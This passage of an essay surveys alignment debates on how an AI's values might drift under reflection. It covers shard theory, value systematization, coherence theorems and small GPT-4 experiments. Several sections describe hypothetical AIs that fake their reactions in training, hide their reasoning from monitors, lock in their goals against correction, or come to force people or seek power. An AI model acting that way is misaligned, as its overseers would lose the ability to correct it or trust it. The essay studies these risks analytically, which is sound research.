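| Distance does not matter | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 |
| I need not give up most of what I have | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **Lowest, so she drops it** | Distance does not matter (0.5) | I need not give up most of what I have (0.6) |

Under the same rule, she now drops the third commitment and gives most of what she has to strangers. She began with the same commitments and weights in both cases, and only the order of her thoughts differed. Each result is stable once she reaches it, because bringing back the dropped commitment would also bring back the conflict, and that commitment would again have the lowest weight.

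The order matters here because the second and third commitments start close together. The second overtakes the third only if it gains more than 0.1. If the second had started at 0.3, a gain of 0.2 would have raised it to 0.5, and she would have dropped it in either order. Her duty to help, the strongest of the three, survives in both cases. This could reassure Turner, who is mainly concerned with a shard that is already dominant.

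But she can also drop a strong commitment if she neglects it for long enough. Suppose she keeps returning to the other two. She reasons that if distance doesn't matter, and she clearly need not ruin herself for strangers abroad, then she need not ruin herself for people nearby either. After one round these commitments are at 0.7 and 0.8, after a second they are at 0.9 and 1, and after a third both are at 1. The duty to help is still at 0.9, so she drops it. Something like this may have happened to the people Soares mentions who read some philosophy books and then commit themselves completely to religion or nihilism.

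She could avoid the problem by considering every pair before dropping anything. Each commitment belongs to two pairs, so it gains 0.4, and the weights become 1, 0.9 and 1. She then drops the second commitment, whatever order she considered the pairs in. This is easy with three commitments, but a mind with a thousand heuristics has 499,500 pairs to consider, and some conflicts involve more than two heuristics. In practice, something has to determine which conflicts it considers first.

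Whether her evening of thought counts as value drift depends on what the extra 0.2 represents. If the two commitments really are reasons for each other, she has learned something, and dropping the weakest commitment right away would have been hasty. If dwelling on any pair of ideas makes both feel more compelling, her values changed because of what she happened to think about. She may not be able to tell which happened, because the commitments feel equally convincing either way.

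### Turner's reply

Turner agreed that reflection seems sensitive in some ways, but thought that goal preservation would protect the robot's concern for diamonds. A robot motivated mainly by diamonds, he argued, would reject any utility function it expected to produce no diamonds. He called the case for this pretty strong if the diamond shard is strong when the shards reach their agreement, but said it needed more serious work, such as a mathematical theory of how values form coalitions.

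His reply works well against a settlement with no diamonds, but it is less useful for choosing among settlements that include some. A robot that devotes a tenth of its resources to diamonds and one that devotes nine tenths both make a great many, so the prediction "no diamonds" rules out neither. If the robot has a separate shard for glitter, the settlement could also give a large share to glass.

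The reply also assumes that the robot can foresee where its reflection will lead. For the woman with three commitments, keeping the first and third preserves a total of 1.5 by her starting weights, while keeping the first and second preserves 1.4. If she knew how her evening would end and judged the result by those weights, she would skip the evening and drop the second commitment at once, so the order of her thoughts would make no difference. But while someone can know what a pill does without swallowing it, they often cannot know where an argument leads without thinking it through, and by then it may have changed their weights. A robot that runs experiments on copies of itself could let a copy do the thinking and then examine the result, but it would still have to decide whether the copy had been corrupted or had discovered something.

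On the mockery example, Turner asked how much evidence a shard's loudness provides that a person will endorse it. He is more likely to endorse something he often enjoys, though there are obvious exceptions. In his view, a strong influence in its own context isn't enough for a shard to survive, because it must also be active broadly and during reflection. The enjoyment of mockery fails this test because it is active in only a few settings and conflicts with kindness, empathy and altruism, which are active when the person reflects. Turner concluded that one way a mind loses a shard is through direct conflict with other powerful shards. Such losses have an understandable cause, so Soares's example doesn't show that a mind can lose anything for reasons nobody could understand.

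Many conflicts are milder. A shard for making diamonds and a shard for making staples compete for energy and materials, but neither aims to prevent what the other produces. Turner expects such shards to gain from trade. For instance, if one kind of comet is better for making diamonds and another for making staples, the robot could use each for the product it suits. He did not claim to have fully answered Soares's objection, which he called a live worry.

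The distinction between values that compete for resources and values that directly oppose each other is useful, but its implications for safety are not reassuring. Honesty conflicts with whatever the AI could gain by lying, and a reluctance to harm people conflicts with any plan that would harm them. These restraints directly oppose powerful motives whenever they have any effect, so by Turner's account a mind is more likely to lose them than its desire for staples.

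Turner's account also fits the case of mockery better than the case of concern for others that fades with distance. Someone in the second case has to decide what their concern covers. They can't settle that with a rule about which shards survive, because they don't have two shards of which only one can survive.

### Training a mind to reflect

A commenter on the exchange suggested that, if shard theory is basically right, self-reflection is a context like any other. Trainers could put the robot in situations that make it reflect and reward it for concluding that it wants more diamonds. The diamond shard should then become active during reflection as well as in mazes. The commenter's remaining question was how far rewards for finding diamonds in mazes would already have this effect. *The alignment stability problem*, which asks how an AI that keeps learning could stay aligned, calls Turner's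 broader proposal of rewarding the robot with diamonds across many cognitive tasks "as good an answer as we've got".

This proposal answers part of Soares's objection. If a mind's way of settling conflicts is itself a learned habit, trainers can influence it. They could present an AI with many cases like the one about distance and reward it whenever it extends its concern.

Training an AI to resolve conflicts well has two difficulties. First, the AI might fake its reactions. Turner's robot cannot do this in its first lessons with diamonds, but it might in lessons on reflection, because a robot that reflects on its motives already has a model of itself and may soon have one of its training. It could learn to say that it wants more diamonds whenever it recognizes the exercise. Second, the trainers can reward good resolutions only for the conflicts they think to pose. The AI would have to apply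 the habit to later conflicts, perhaps over questions that no person has considered.

Charlie Steiner's *Shard theory alignment requires magic* (2023) adds a problem of timing. By "magic" Steiner means steps that nobody yet knows how to carry out. He argued that an AI that becomes self-reflective too early will lock in simple goals that its developers don't want, while one that does so too late will already have begun to exploit its reward signal in unintended ways. He doubted that anyone was ready to work out how to control the timing. Turner replied that values might form so robustly that most choices would work, though nobody could yet be confident of this. Steiner asked how anyone would find that out. Turner's suggestion may well be true, but developers who act on it would be relying on something they have not established.

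### Kwa's conditions for a predictable outcome

Soares had told David Udell that he would be more interested in shard theory if its supporters said what must be true about the world for it to work. Thomas Kwa's *Failure modes in a shard theory alignment plan* (2022) attempts to do this, drawing on an hour of brainstorming with Udell. The plan they examined has three stages. Researchers first measure how different reward schedules shape behaviour in existing systems. They then use the results to give a powerful system shards for corrigibility, so that it allows people to modify it. Finally, they scale the system up to superintelligence and let its values form. Kwa uses "values" only for patterns of behaviour that are stable under reflection, so in his terms the system starts with tendencies and later builds values from them.

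Kwa's most important condition for the last stage is that predictable ways of forming values, such as bargaining among shards, come before unpredictable ones, such as "alien philosophical reflection". The woman's three commitments show why the order matters. If she settles her conflict at the start, an observer who knows the weights 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6 and the rule she follows can work out the result. If she does some philosophy first, the observer must also know which commitments she will consider together, for how long, and how much this will change her views.

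The bargaining has to come first, and the agreement has to last. After deciding that distance matters, she might spend the next evening on the thoughts that would have led her to the opposite view. Turner's values handshake would prevent this if it produced a reflectively stable utility function. But Steiner fears an early and final agreement because it could lock in motives that are still crude. Waiting gives the motives time to develop, but it also gives the mind more time to start on philosophy. The plan works only if the shards become good enough to keep before philosophy begins to change them, and neither Kwa nor Steiner gives a reason to expect that.

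Kwa and Udell listed further conditions. Bargaining among shards that point towards something must reliably produce a superintelligence that values that thing. A few shards must not eliminate the others and take complete control, and "shard" must remain a good description of the system's internals as it becomes superintelligent. Corrigibility is especially difficult because it may not have the form of a utility function, yet the system must preserve it while making itself consistent.

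If the shards that protect people are strong enough to make the system safe, they may also keep it from doing much. Kwa imagines that some shards pursue a goal, others oppose any plan that works against people, and the two groups vote on each plan. As the system searches for plans more powerfully, a smaller and smaller proportion of them will pass.

Kwa also describes three ways in which a shard could lose its influence.

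- **Its cue disappears.** A shard for helping people may depend on observations that the system no longer makes in a new environment. The robot's caution failed in the office for this reason.
- **Its goal is unprotected.** If a shard has a goal but does nothing to stop the system from modifying it, other changes will overwrite the goal.
- **It stops developing.** Training might leave the shards for corrigibility limited in intelligence while shards with other goals keep getting smarter, until the corrigible ones no longer have much effect.

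The last of these could happen even after a fair agreement. If the system plans very well for its other goals but only crudely understands what it means to let people correct it, it may find plans that follow the agreement's wording but defeat its purpose. Given how people work, Kwa thought it very likely that forces other than bargaining also shape values. If so, there would be still more ways to fail.

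Another view is that the preferences that prevail under reflection are predictable. A discussion of *Foom and Doom 2* describes an "internal competition argument" that preferences about future outcomes will override a mind's other preferences as it reflects. A commenter on Soares's criticism similarly predicted that the final utility function would mostly extend the one or few shards most closely tied to the planning that carries out the reflection, such as a shard for seeking power or doing science. If either prediction is right, the order in which a mind settles its conflicts matters less than Soares thinks, and the motives that already guide its planning matter more.

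## The view that explicit reasoning replaces heuristics with simpler goals

The woman with three commitments ended her conflict by dropping one, but she could have replaced all three with a single principle behind them, such as reducing suffering wherever it occurs. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, calls this process value systematization. His *Value systematization* (2023) defines it as an agent learning to represent its earlier values as examples or special cases of simpler, broader values. He considers it the most plausible way for an advanced AI to acquire far-reaching goals that give it a reason to seize power.

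### How values become special cases

Ngo takes the idea from science, where Newton's mechanics became a special case of general relativity. Scientists balance a theory's simplicity against its fit with the data. A mind that systematizes its values balances simplicity against what Ngo calls conservatism, which means keeping the values and goals it already has. He uses "values" in a narrower sense than the one used here, to mean only what an agent finds desirable for its own sake. He doubts, though, that motives divide cleanly into ends and means.

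Ngo's clearest example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people and come to care mainly about maximizing welfare. Their theory gives definite answers where ordinary intuitions give none, but it also commits them to conclusions that most people reject. He thinks the theory appeals mainly to people who care far more about simplicity than about preserving their existing values. Other changes preserve more of a person's earlier values. Separate worries about damage to forests, rivers and animals may become a general commitment to the environment, or a child's desire to win games may become an adult's desire for large achievements.

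A value can lose influence in this process. Ngo describes someone who values honesty for its own sake, becomes a utilitarian, concludes that honesty matters only as a means, and starts lying whenever it is useful. He thinks discussions of shards tend to overlook this possibility. Even if shards negotiate, as Turner expects, the resulting coalition may leave some of them with almost no power.

People differ in how much they systematize. *Morality seems like the domain where humans have the strongest instinct*, a comment on Ngo's post, quotes psychologist Jonathan Haidt's interviews about disgusting acts that harm nobody, such as a man having sex with a dead chicken before eating it. Students at the University of Pennsylvania explained their judgments fluently, and 73 percent of them tolerated the chicken story, the only majority among Haidt's twelve groups. Working-class adults he interviewed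 outside a nearby McDonald's were often baffled that he wanted reasons at all. The students were just as likely as anyone else to say that witnessing such acts would bother them, but many of them no longer treated that feeling as grounds for condemning the acts.

These interviews compare groups and don't follow anyone through a change of values, but they suggest that the habit of deriving many judgments from one principle depends on education. The comment proposes that people learned this habit from science and then applied it to values. Ngo himself warns against generalizing from morality, since people rarely feel an urge to systematize their taste in food, and he thinks AIs may systematize their values much less than people do.

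### From "do not lie" to "do not mislead people"

Suppose a man lives by two rules, "do not lie" and "keep promises". He notices that a lie gives someone a false belief about the world, and a promise he later breaks gives someone a false belief about what he will do. So he adopts one rule, "do not mislead people", and treats the old rules as special cases of it. The new rule usually, but not always, gives the same answer as the old ones.

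| Situation | Old rules | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| He hasn't started a report. When his boss asks about it, he says truthfully that he has been thinking about it all week. | Allow it, because he told no lie | Forbids it, because his boss now thinks he has made progress |
| A colleague always halves his estimates. He expects a job to take two hours and tells her four. | Forbid it, because he lied | Allows it, because she ends up with the right figure |
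| He promised to help a friend move on Saturday. On Thursday he tells her that he would rather not. | Forbid it, because he is breaking a promise | Allows it, because she now knows he isn't coming |
| He promised his dying father that he would tend his grave, and after a year he stops. | Forbid it, because he is breaking a promise | Does not apply, because his father can no longer hold a false belief |

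His promise to help on Saturday used to commit him to turning up, but now it only commits him to telling his friend if he isn't coming. His friend could reasonably complain that he no longer keeps promises, while he believes he finally understands what promises are for.

The new rule also settles conflicts that the old ones left open. Suppose a colleague called Ana tells him that she is looking for another job, and he promises to keep it secret. Her manager then asks him about it directly, and refusing to answer would give her away. He has to lie or break his promise, and the old rules don't determine which. Under the new rule, he should tell the manager the truth and then tell Ana what he did, because this leaves nobody with a false belief, while lying would leave the manager with one. His former self might have found this betrayal of Ana's confidence appalling. According to Ngo, a mind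 can either keep its values as they are and accept that they are undefined in many cases, or simplify them and accept that they may change a lot.

Unlike the robot's concern for diamonds, the man's old rules don't give him a reason to keep them. His rule "do not lie", like most people's, is about what he says now, not about reducing the number of lies. A commenter on Ngo's post observed that someone who lives by such a rule won't tell one lie now for a 10 percent chance of avoiding twenty later. Someone who wanted as few lies as possible would, because the lie prevents 0.1 × 20 = 2 others on average. Adopting a new principle is neither a lie nor a broken promise, so neither of the man's rules gives him a reason against it, even if he foresees that he will lie to his colleague as a result. His rules are like Ronya's goal of eating cake when it appears, on the reading that gave her no reason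 to keep that goal.

He may go on to see "do not mislead people" as a special case of "help people make good decisions", and that as a special case of "make people's lives go well". He would then lie whenever he thought lying would make people's lives go better. Ngo argues that conservatism should keep an AI from ending up with an absurd goal, such as filling the universe with tiny molecular shapes, because its earlier versions would find that goal alien. This protection is weaker if the AI reaches the goal in many small steps and judges each step only by the values it holds at that point.

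### What could make an AI systematize

Training could replace heuristics with simpler goals without any deliberate reasoning by the AI. Neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and developers reinforce this tendency because simple solutions generalize better. In what researchers call grokking, a network stops improving on its training examples and then, if training continues, becomes much better on new ones. The usual explanation is that it has found a simpler rule. Ngo summarizes his idea as "grokking values". An AI could also reason about which new values would best cover its present ones, and later training could build its conclusions into the network.

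Other pressures favour keeping values as they are. Each training step changes a network only slightly, and developers want systems that behave reliably from one version to the next. Ngo also points out that human brains have less capacity and less data than artificial networks, so an AI may need simple values less than people do. He expects early human-level AIs to be more conservative about their values than people are.

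It is hard to predict which simpler values an AI would adopt. In Ngo's examples, obedience and human morality might combine into a goal of doing what people would want under ideal conditions. Morality and a habit of coordinating with other AIs might become benevolence towards all agents. But curiosity, a liking for new tools and a tendency to stockpile resources might become a desire for power over the world. The same AI could start with all of these values. A commenter thought an AI was more likely to want power only as a means, as human political movements do. Ngo replied that its final goals would probably resemble whatever training had rewarded, including gaining tools and resources.

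Values that don't fit the new scheme may disappear. If an AI combines all but one of its values under a single principle, the remaining value takes up a disproportionate share of the complexity, and training could simplify the network considerably by discarding it. Turner's robot might bring diamonds, power and games under the principle "control resources", leaving caution as the only exception. It could then lose its caution even if no other motive opposed it.

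Ngo calls the narrowing of an agent's values concretization, and thinks it could also make AIs safer. If an AI behaves well only to further some hidden goal, and that goal rarely affects what it does, training may simplify the AI into one that just wants to behave well. But systematization could also happen after training, when the AI encounters something new. Ngo compares this to a politician who promises to govern well and thinks seriously about what to do with power only after winning the election. An AI whose values had shifted this way might keep behaving as before because that served its new goals, so its developers might not notice.

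### Why not keep the old values?

A commenter who had once proposed a nearly identical theory asked why a mind would replace its values with a simpler goal. If it values X, Y and Z and finds that a simpler W generates all three, it can use W as a shortcut when it has little time to plan, and check now and then that W still serves X, Y and Z. To replace them with W, it would need a drive to simplify strong enough to outweigh many of its other values combined, and the commenter saw no reason to expect one.

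This commenter thought people systematize because they reason at several levels of detail. Someone who loves Alice and Bob, and is thinking about national politics, will find it easier to aim at a healthy economy than to work out what each policy does to the two of them. If u scores the detailed situation s of Alice and Bob, then the score of an economic state e is the average of u over the situations that e makes likely:

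U(e) = E[u(s) | e]

In this example, the economy matters only because Alice and Bob matter. An ideal agent would never forget that, but people do, and the more often they think about the economy, the more they care about it for its own sake. On this account, systematization in people is largely value drift.

Ngo agreed that this happens, but thought a more important cause was that discovering a higher-level idea often changes the lower-level ones. Before Darwin, people had a notion that organisms suited their surroundings, mixed up with their religious beliefs, and Darwin's theory showed that this notion had never been clear. Similarly, if someone's values don't determine what counts as lying, they can't simply keep those values and check W against them. Ngo therefore claimed that a mind will systematize insofar as it values simplicity, and also insofar as its picture of the world is incomplete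 and it wants preferences that are well defined across a wide range of situations.

The two of them discussed the example of someone who wants a certain gear to turn once a minute. The commenter argued that learning how the rest of the machine works gives that person no reason to want anything else. Ngo replied that if the gear keeps repairing itself with new atoms, "this gear" becomes hard to define, and "the gear that moves the piston" may be simpler to care about. The commenter answered that the person would then have learned what they valued all along. The man who cancels on Thursday could make the same claim about his promises. One test is whether he would have accepted giving notice as a fair reading of "keep promises" before he adopted the new rule. If he would have thought it a shabby excuse, his values have changed.

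Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about the philosophy of values, asked why conflicts between values need fixing at all, since people constantly go with whichever value feels stronger at the time, without thinking about it. The other commenter likewise noted that people who live by rules hesitate when two rules conflict but then choose, as though adding up scores for each option. Ngo replied that people approve of pulling a lever to divert a runaway trolley onto one person but not of pushing someone onto the tracks, even though they also say that it makes no moral difference whether one acts with a lever or with one's hands. A set of scores could reproduce these choices only through many arbitrary settings, and where two rules clash, the result would depend heavily on those settings.

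Wei Dai's suggestion always produces an action, so conflict alone doesn't force a mind to systematize, unless inconsistency proves harmful. But the suggestion works less well for decisions made in advance. When the pretzel eater decides about the pill at her desk, she can't consult the feeling she will have in the kitchen. An AI writing instructions for its successor also has to state its values ahead of time. Wei Dai gave a similar explanation for why people simplify their morals. Reasoning explicitly about values requires putting them into words or symbols, and people can handle only a simplified version in that form. He also suggested that people instinctively apply to values a preference for simplicity that works well for beliefs. Two further explanations, including that philosophers compete for status with elegant theories, depend on human social life. He was unsure whether any of these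 explanations applied to AI. The one about words could well apply, since language models do much of their reasoning in words.

A mind could also resolve conflicts between its values by making them more complicated. Another commenter suggested adding an exception for each conflict, so that one rule overrides another in that kind of case. Chess players improve in roughly this way, starting with fixed values for the pieces and ending with judgments so full of exceptions that they can hardly state them. Someone objected that in chess one simple value, winning, determines which exceptions are right. The commenter replied that a person's sense of whether a choice went well could provide the same kind of feedback.

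### Principles, urges and the part that plans

Some people may only appear to have systematized their values. One commenter on Ngo's post suspected that many self-described hardcore utilitarians have a "somewhat confused verbal part" that fights with the rest of the mind and sometimes suppresses it. Another compared the stated principle to a map, arguing that the person's values haven't changed and that following the map against them will probably make the person feel bad. Haidt's students fit this description to some extent, since the chicken story still bothered them.

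Ngo had earlier answered part of this by distinguishing the general concepts and goals that brains form all the time from high-level systematizing, which some people do far more than others of similar intelligence. He thought this difference meant there was something real to explain. He also thought that people should neither fully systematize nor fully conserve their values, and that working out how much to systematize would require a theory of cognition and morality that nobody has yet. Neither point shows that a person's other motives eventually come to agree with the principle they state.

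In a mind that can edit itself, explicit reasoning might permanently override the heuristics. A utilitarian parent can decide that her own children matter no more than anyone else's, but she can't delete her preference for them. An AI that came to see a similar preference as an error might be able to delete it.

The commenter on Soares's criticism who expected the planning shards to prevail gave a related reason. They feel an urge to eat ice cream whenever they see it, which is very different from believing that eating ice cream is morally valuable in itself. They don't expect the urge to be among the things they would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. They see it as something like stray code attached to the mind, which they have to plan around when acting on motives they endorse. They expected many of an AI's safety properties to be similar urges, relatively weak and added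 on to its main thinking, while a motive such as doing science or seeking power would be involved in planning from the start.

This prediction depends on whether training makes good motives part of the AI's planning. If developers only penalize an AI for bad actions, they may produce reflexes that don't influence its plans, but if they reward it for considering people's interests while it plans, those interests may become part of the planning, as diamonds did for Turner's robot. A planner also needs a goal, and the commenter's suggestion that this would be science or power is a guess.

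### Counterfactual priority change

Ngo's process requires a mind to want simple or well-defined values. Lucassen and colleagues describe a process, counterfactual priority change, that mainly requires skill at planning. Under this rule, described earlier, an agent steps back from its current task whenever replanning from a higher level would change what it does next.

Suppose an AI agent at a company has four aims, from the broadest to the most immediate: help the company, recommend a supplier, compare prices, and repair a broken link to supplier A's price list. While working on the link, it learns that supplier A has closed. If it replanned from "compare prices", it would turn to supplier B, so it should abandon the repair. An agent wastes time if it steps back to a broader aim so early that it only works out the same plan again, or so late that it has kept working on a plan it will abandon.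 Replanning from every aim after every step would be slow and take a lot of computation, so Lucassen and colleagues don't expect any real agent to follow the rule exactly. They expect more capable agents to come closer to it.

If the agent would give up "help the company" after examining it, the same rule requires the agent to reconsider that aim immediately, even though its task was only to repair a link. The argument depends on the agent giving up the aim, but there is no explanation of why it would. If helping the company is its highest aim, the agent has no other standard by which to reject it.

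In one of three preliminary experiments in 2024, Lucassen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 quadratic equations that can't be solved by factoring, told them to try factoring first, and recorded when they switched to the quadratic formula. They also interrupted the reasoning at intervals to ask whether the model should change its approach. A model that followed the rule perfectly would answer yes only at the point where it switched. GPT-4 said yes noticeably more often just before it switched, whereas GPT-3.5-turbo showed almost the opposite pattern. The result depends partly on how the question was worded, because different wordings produced quite different answers and the researchers had to choose one arbitrarily.

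Another experiment tested whether models adjust their choices as they learn. GPT-3.5-turbo and three versions of GPT-4 chose repeatedly among three levers with average payouts of 50, 100 and 150. The payouts varied randomly, which made the best lever harder to identify. No model reliably settled on the best lever. GPT-3.5-turbo did worst, and none of the GPT-4 versions was consistently better than the others.

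The third experiment looked for circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The researchers had GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 choose between two cards at a time from the game Dominion, using 50 random sets of six cards, and then asked each model whether to remove each cycle. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo and chose to remove them every time, under all six wordings of the question, while GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes kept them.

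Lucassen and colleagues thought the smaller number of circular preferences could mean that more capable models are approaching a stable set of preferences that still lets people correct them, or that they are on their way to resisting correction. They took GPT-4's readiness to remove circular preferences as a sign that more capable models would also abandon an unstable commitment to human aims if they examined it. That inference goes well beyond the experiment, because in Dominion the model already has an aim, winning. Circular preferences about cards are mistakes by that standard, and a model can correct them without questioning the aim.

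### Herd's case that language models will examine their goals

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher with a background in cognitive neuroscience, argues that an AI might question even the top-level goal of its plan. In *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025), he imagines SuperClaude, a successor to today's language models that is helpful, harmless and honest, handles long tasks, and can remember some of its conclusions.

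SuperClaude finishes sorting a set of product reviews and asks itself why it was sorting them. It was doing so to evaluate the product, as a user had asked. Normally it would then hand over the results. But training has taught it to check what each subgoal is for, and only a label separates the user's request from a subgoal, so at some point it may ask why it does what users ask. Its training produced that tendency, and neither SuperClaude nor its developers know exactly what goal the training instilled. The agent would then have an aim above "help the company", the highest goal on its list.

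Herd accepts that an agent has no reason to question its highest goal if doing so would only change it. An agent whose goal is to fetch coffee, for example, won't fetch it if it decides to do something else. But misunderstanding a goal also makes an agent worse at achieving it. A network's representation of a goal is always somewhat imprecise, so an agent that wants to succeed has a reason to work out what the goal really is.

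SuperClaude could reach dangerous conclusions if it asks how its goals would apply if it ran the world. That situation is unlike anything in its training, so its training may not determine the answer. It might conclude that it should follow instructions, or be helpful in the way its makers intended. It might instead decide that avoiding harm outweighs everything else and requires forcing people to be safe. Or it might decide that it was never following instructions, only responding to earlier text, and can choose its own goals. Herd tried listing the goals that would explain how current models behave, and doubted that the intended one was more likely than all the others combined. He rightly calls this estimate "incredibly inexact", since the length of the list depends on the imagination of whoever writes it.

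Herd considers several reasons to think this won't happen or won't matter. One is that a nice AI would choose nice goals, just as a kind ten-year-old rarely becomes a cruel adult. But he attributes the child's stability to brain mechanisms for empathy and social reward that keep working as the child grows up. Language models lack these mechanisms, and he thinks their values are more like habits.

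Another reason to expect stable goals is that developers train models to stay on task. Herd replies that this training discourages a model from changing its goals only while the model still tries to do so in training, so it may suppress the tendency only barely enough. For example, with invented numbers, a model that reconsiders its goals in one task out of a million would almost never be penalized for it in training, but would do it about a thousand times in a billion tasks after release. If the model can remember its conclusions, reconsidering once might be enough to change its goals. Training on long tasks also teaches a model to persist with whatever goal it has, including a bad one.

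Developers could instead train a model specifically not to reason about its highest goals, or monitor its written reasoning for signs that it is doing so. Herd thinks both could delay the problem, perhaps long enough for the AI to help align its successors. But the model would have to understand every complex system except itself, and a capable one might learn to hide its reasoning. He also considers that SuperClaude might conclude it has no goals of its own. He doubts this would last, because a user may one day ask it to pursue something to the best of its ability, and it may realize that this means making the goal permanent.

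Once an AI has decided which of its goals matter most, it has a reason to protect them from later change. Herd once hoped that this would fix good goals in place early, much as Turner expects to happen with the diamond shard. Herd now thinks this is unlikely, because an AI that is about to make its goals permanent has good reason to check first that they are right. That check would begin the examination he worries about.

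In September 2025 Herd knew of no experiment that had directly tested his argument. A commenter compared a language model's goal of following instructions to thirst. People can understand why they get thirsty and question whether they want to, but they can't decide to stop being thirsty. The commenter thought the goal of following instructions might be nearly as deeply ingrained, given how much training goes into it, and found it hard to imagine a model reasoning its way out of it.

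Thirst is a counterexample to the idea that motives must take part in planning to survive, because it usually prevails and hardly depends on anyone's endorsement. But thirst keeps returning because the body produces it whatever the person thinks, and an AI that could retrain itself would not face that limit. The commenter also allowed that a model might keep the goal of following instructions but misinterpret what that involves. Several conclusions on Herd's list fit this description. For instance, the SuperClaude that forces people to be safe still believes it is being harmless.

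## Whether conflicting values must become consistent

Turner, Soares and Ngo all expect a reflective mind to end its internal conflicts, whether its shards reach an agreement, it drops a commitment or it adopts a simpler value. They disagree about which values it will have afterwards. Their disagreement turns on five questions:

1. Does inconsistency among a mind's values force it to change them?
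2. Does examining values change them, even when nothing forces a change?
3. When a mind's values change, does its behaviour follow?
4. Do trained language models show any of these effects?
5. How far does evidence about people apply to artificial minds?

If a mind can tolerate conflicts among its values, it may never need to negotiate a compromise among them or adopt a simpler goal, and its heuristics could stay much as they are. The usual argument against this is that acting on inconsistent values wastes resources.

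### Paying to go in circles

Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) gives the example of an agent with circular preferences about ice cream. The agent will pay to swap vanilla for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. If each swap costs a penny, an agent that starts with vanilla and makes all three swaps ends up with vanilla again and three pennies fewer, and is ready to start again. Philosophers call this a money pump.

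A mind made of heuristics could have circular preferences even if each heuristic is consistent. Suppose three equally strong heuristics rank the flavours as follows, and the mind chooses between two flavours by picking the one whose supporting heuristics have more combined strength.

| Heuristic | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Chocolate | Strawberry | Vanilla |
| Two | Strawberry | Vanilla | Chocolate |
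| Three | Vanilla | Chocolate | Strawberry |

Chocolate beats strawberry, strawberry beats vanilla, and vanilla beats chocolate, each by two to one. In elections, political scientists call this pattern a Condorcet cycle. A commenter on Thornley's post noted that such a cycle persists unless one group of voters is at least as large as the other two combined. Similarly, a heuristic stronger than the other two combined would break the cycle, so a robot with a dominant diamond shard is less at risk of one.

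The pump can arise without anyone designing it. Suppose the pretzel eater sees a $3 bag in the supermarket every week and buys it. The next day, at her desk, she messages her flatmate to throw it out. Each decision fits the motives active at the time, but together they cost her $156 a year.

Some theorists have drawn a prediction about AI from cases like these. Adam Bales sets out their argument in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* in order to criticize it. According to the argument, if an agent doesn't maximize expected utility, someone could offer it a series of trades that guarantees it a loss. Sophisticated systems will probably act competently, and competent agents don't accept such trades, so sophisticated systems will probably maximize expected utility. They would then be coherent in the strict sense that all their preferences could be represented as maximizing the expected value of a single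 utility function.

The ice cream agent may not have to make its preferences consistent, however. It may never meet a trader who offers all three swaps. Katja Grace (2021) defends a version of the argument in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, but says only that an incoherent agent does worse "at least in some situations, though they may not arise". If the agent does meet such a trader, it can stop after one round of trades and keep all three preferences. Thornley also points out that the trades are wasteful if the agent cares about flavours, but may be exactly what it wants if it cares about sequences of trades.

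An agent might also lose money and have no reason of its own to stop. A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), a post by alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell, described an agent that looks only at the next trade. It gets what it prefers in every trade, so its losses give it no motive to change. The commenter expected it to change only if something outside it, such as a training process, penalized those losses.

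### Preferences with gaps

Avoiding circles is also not enough to make a mind coherent. The standard result here is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which says that an agent's preferences can be represented as maximizing expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
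- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance p of X to the same chance of Y when the rest of the gamble is identical.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

The theorem doesn't show what happens to an agent that violates its axioms. Thornley reviewed the results that writers on AI had cited as proof that incoherent agents must sometimes do worse by their own standards, and found that none of them proves it. The complete class theorem, for example, concerns strategies that are worse than others, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

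Thornley mainly challenges completeness. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album might prefer neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg. But she may well still have no preference, in which case she has what he calls a preferential gap.

A gap can also cost her money. Suppose she has the egg and a dollar. She doesn't prefer them to the album, so she might swap. She doesn't prefer the album to the egg alone, so she might swap again, leaving her a dollar poorer. But her preferences don't force her to make either swap. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. She turned down the egg with the dollar when she took the album, so she won't now accept the egg alone. He shows that an agent can follow this policy without ever acting against a preference if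 its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. The policy makes such an agent immune to every money pump of this kind.

One critic objected that the title was false, since the theorems exist and bear on coherence, and challenged Thornley to describe a powerful and useful system with incomplete preferences. Another commenter suggested that a system might have incomplete preferences because complete ones would take too much computation. It might also copy human values, including their gaps. Or its developers might train it to do nothing in unfamiliar situations, so that it takes the default regardless of what trade is offered. The dispute over the title is mostly about words, but these cases are plausible.

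A more damaging reply is that a mind following Thornley's policy may come to look coherent anyway. Each choice rules out some later ones, so after enough choices an observer could describe the mind as if it had complete preferences. Another commenter compared this to choice-supportive bias, people's tendency to think better of an option once they have chosen it, and suggested that such habits make people more consistent over time. If so, a mind could become consistent without reflecting, but the order in which it met its options would determine its final preferences. Someone who met the album first might come to treat it as worth more than any egg, while someone with the same initial preferences who met the options in a different order might end up with the opposite ranking.

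### A committee whose members can veto

A mind whose motives can each block a change would be expected to have gaps in its preferences. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), Wentworth describes an agent as a committee that acts only when all its members agree. In his example, one member wants pepperoni on the pizza and the other wants mushrooms. They will trade plain cheese for either topping, but they won't then swap that topping for the other, because the member who wanted it objects. The committee's choice between pepperoni and mushrooms therefore depends on which it already has, and no utility function over toppings describes that pattern.

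Nobody can money-pump this committee. It accepts a trade only if no member ends up worse off and at least one ends up better off, so the sum of the members' scores rises with every trade and the committee can never return to where it started. Wentworth also showed that, with finitely many options, any preferences without cycles match the choices of some committee of this sort.

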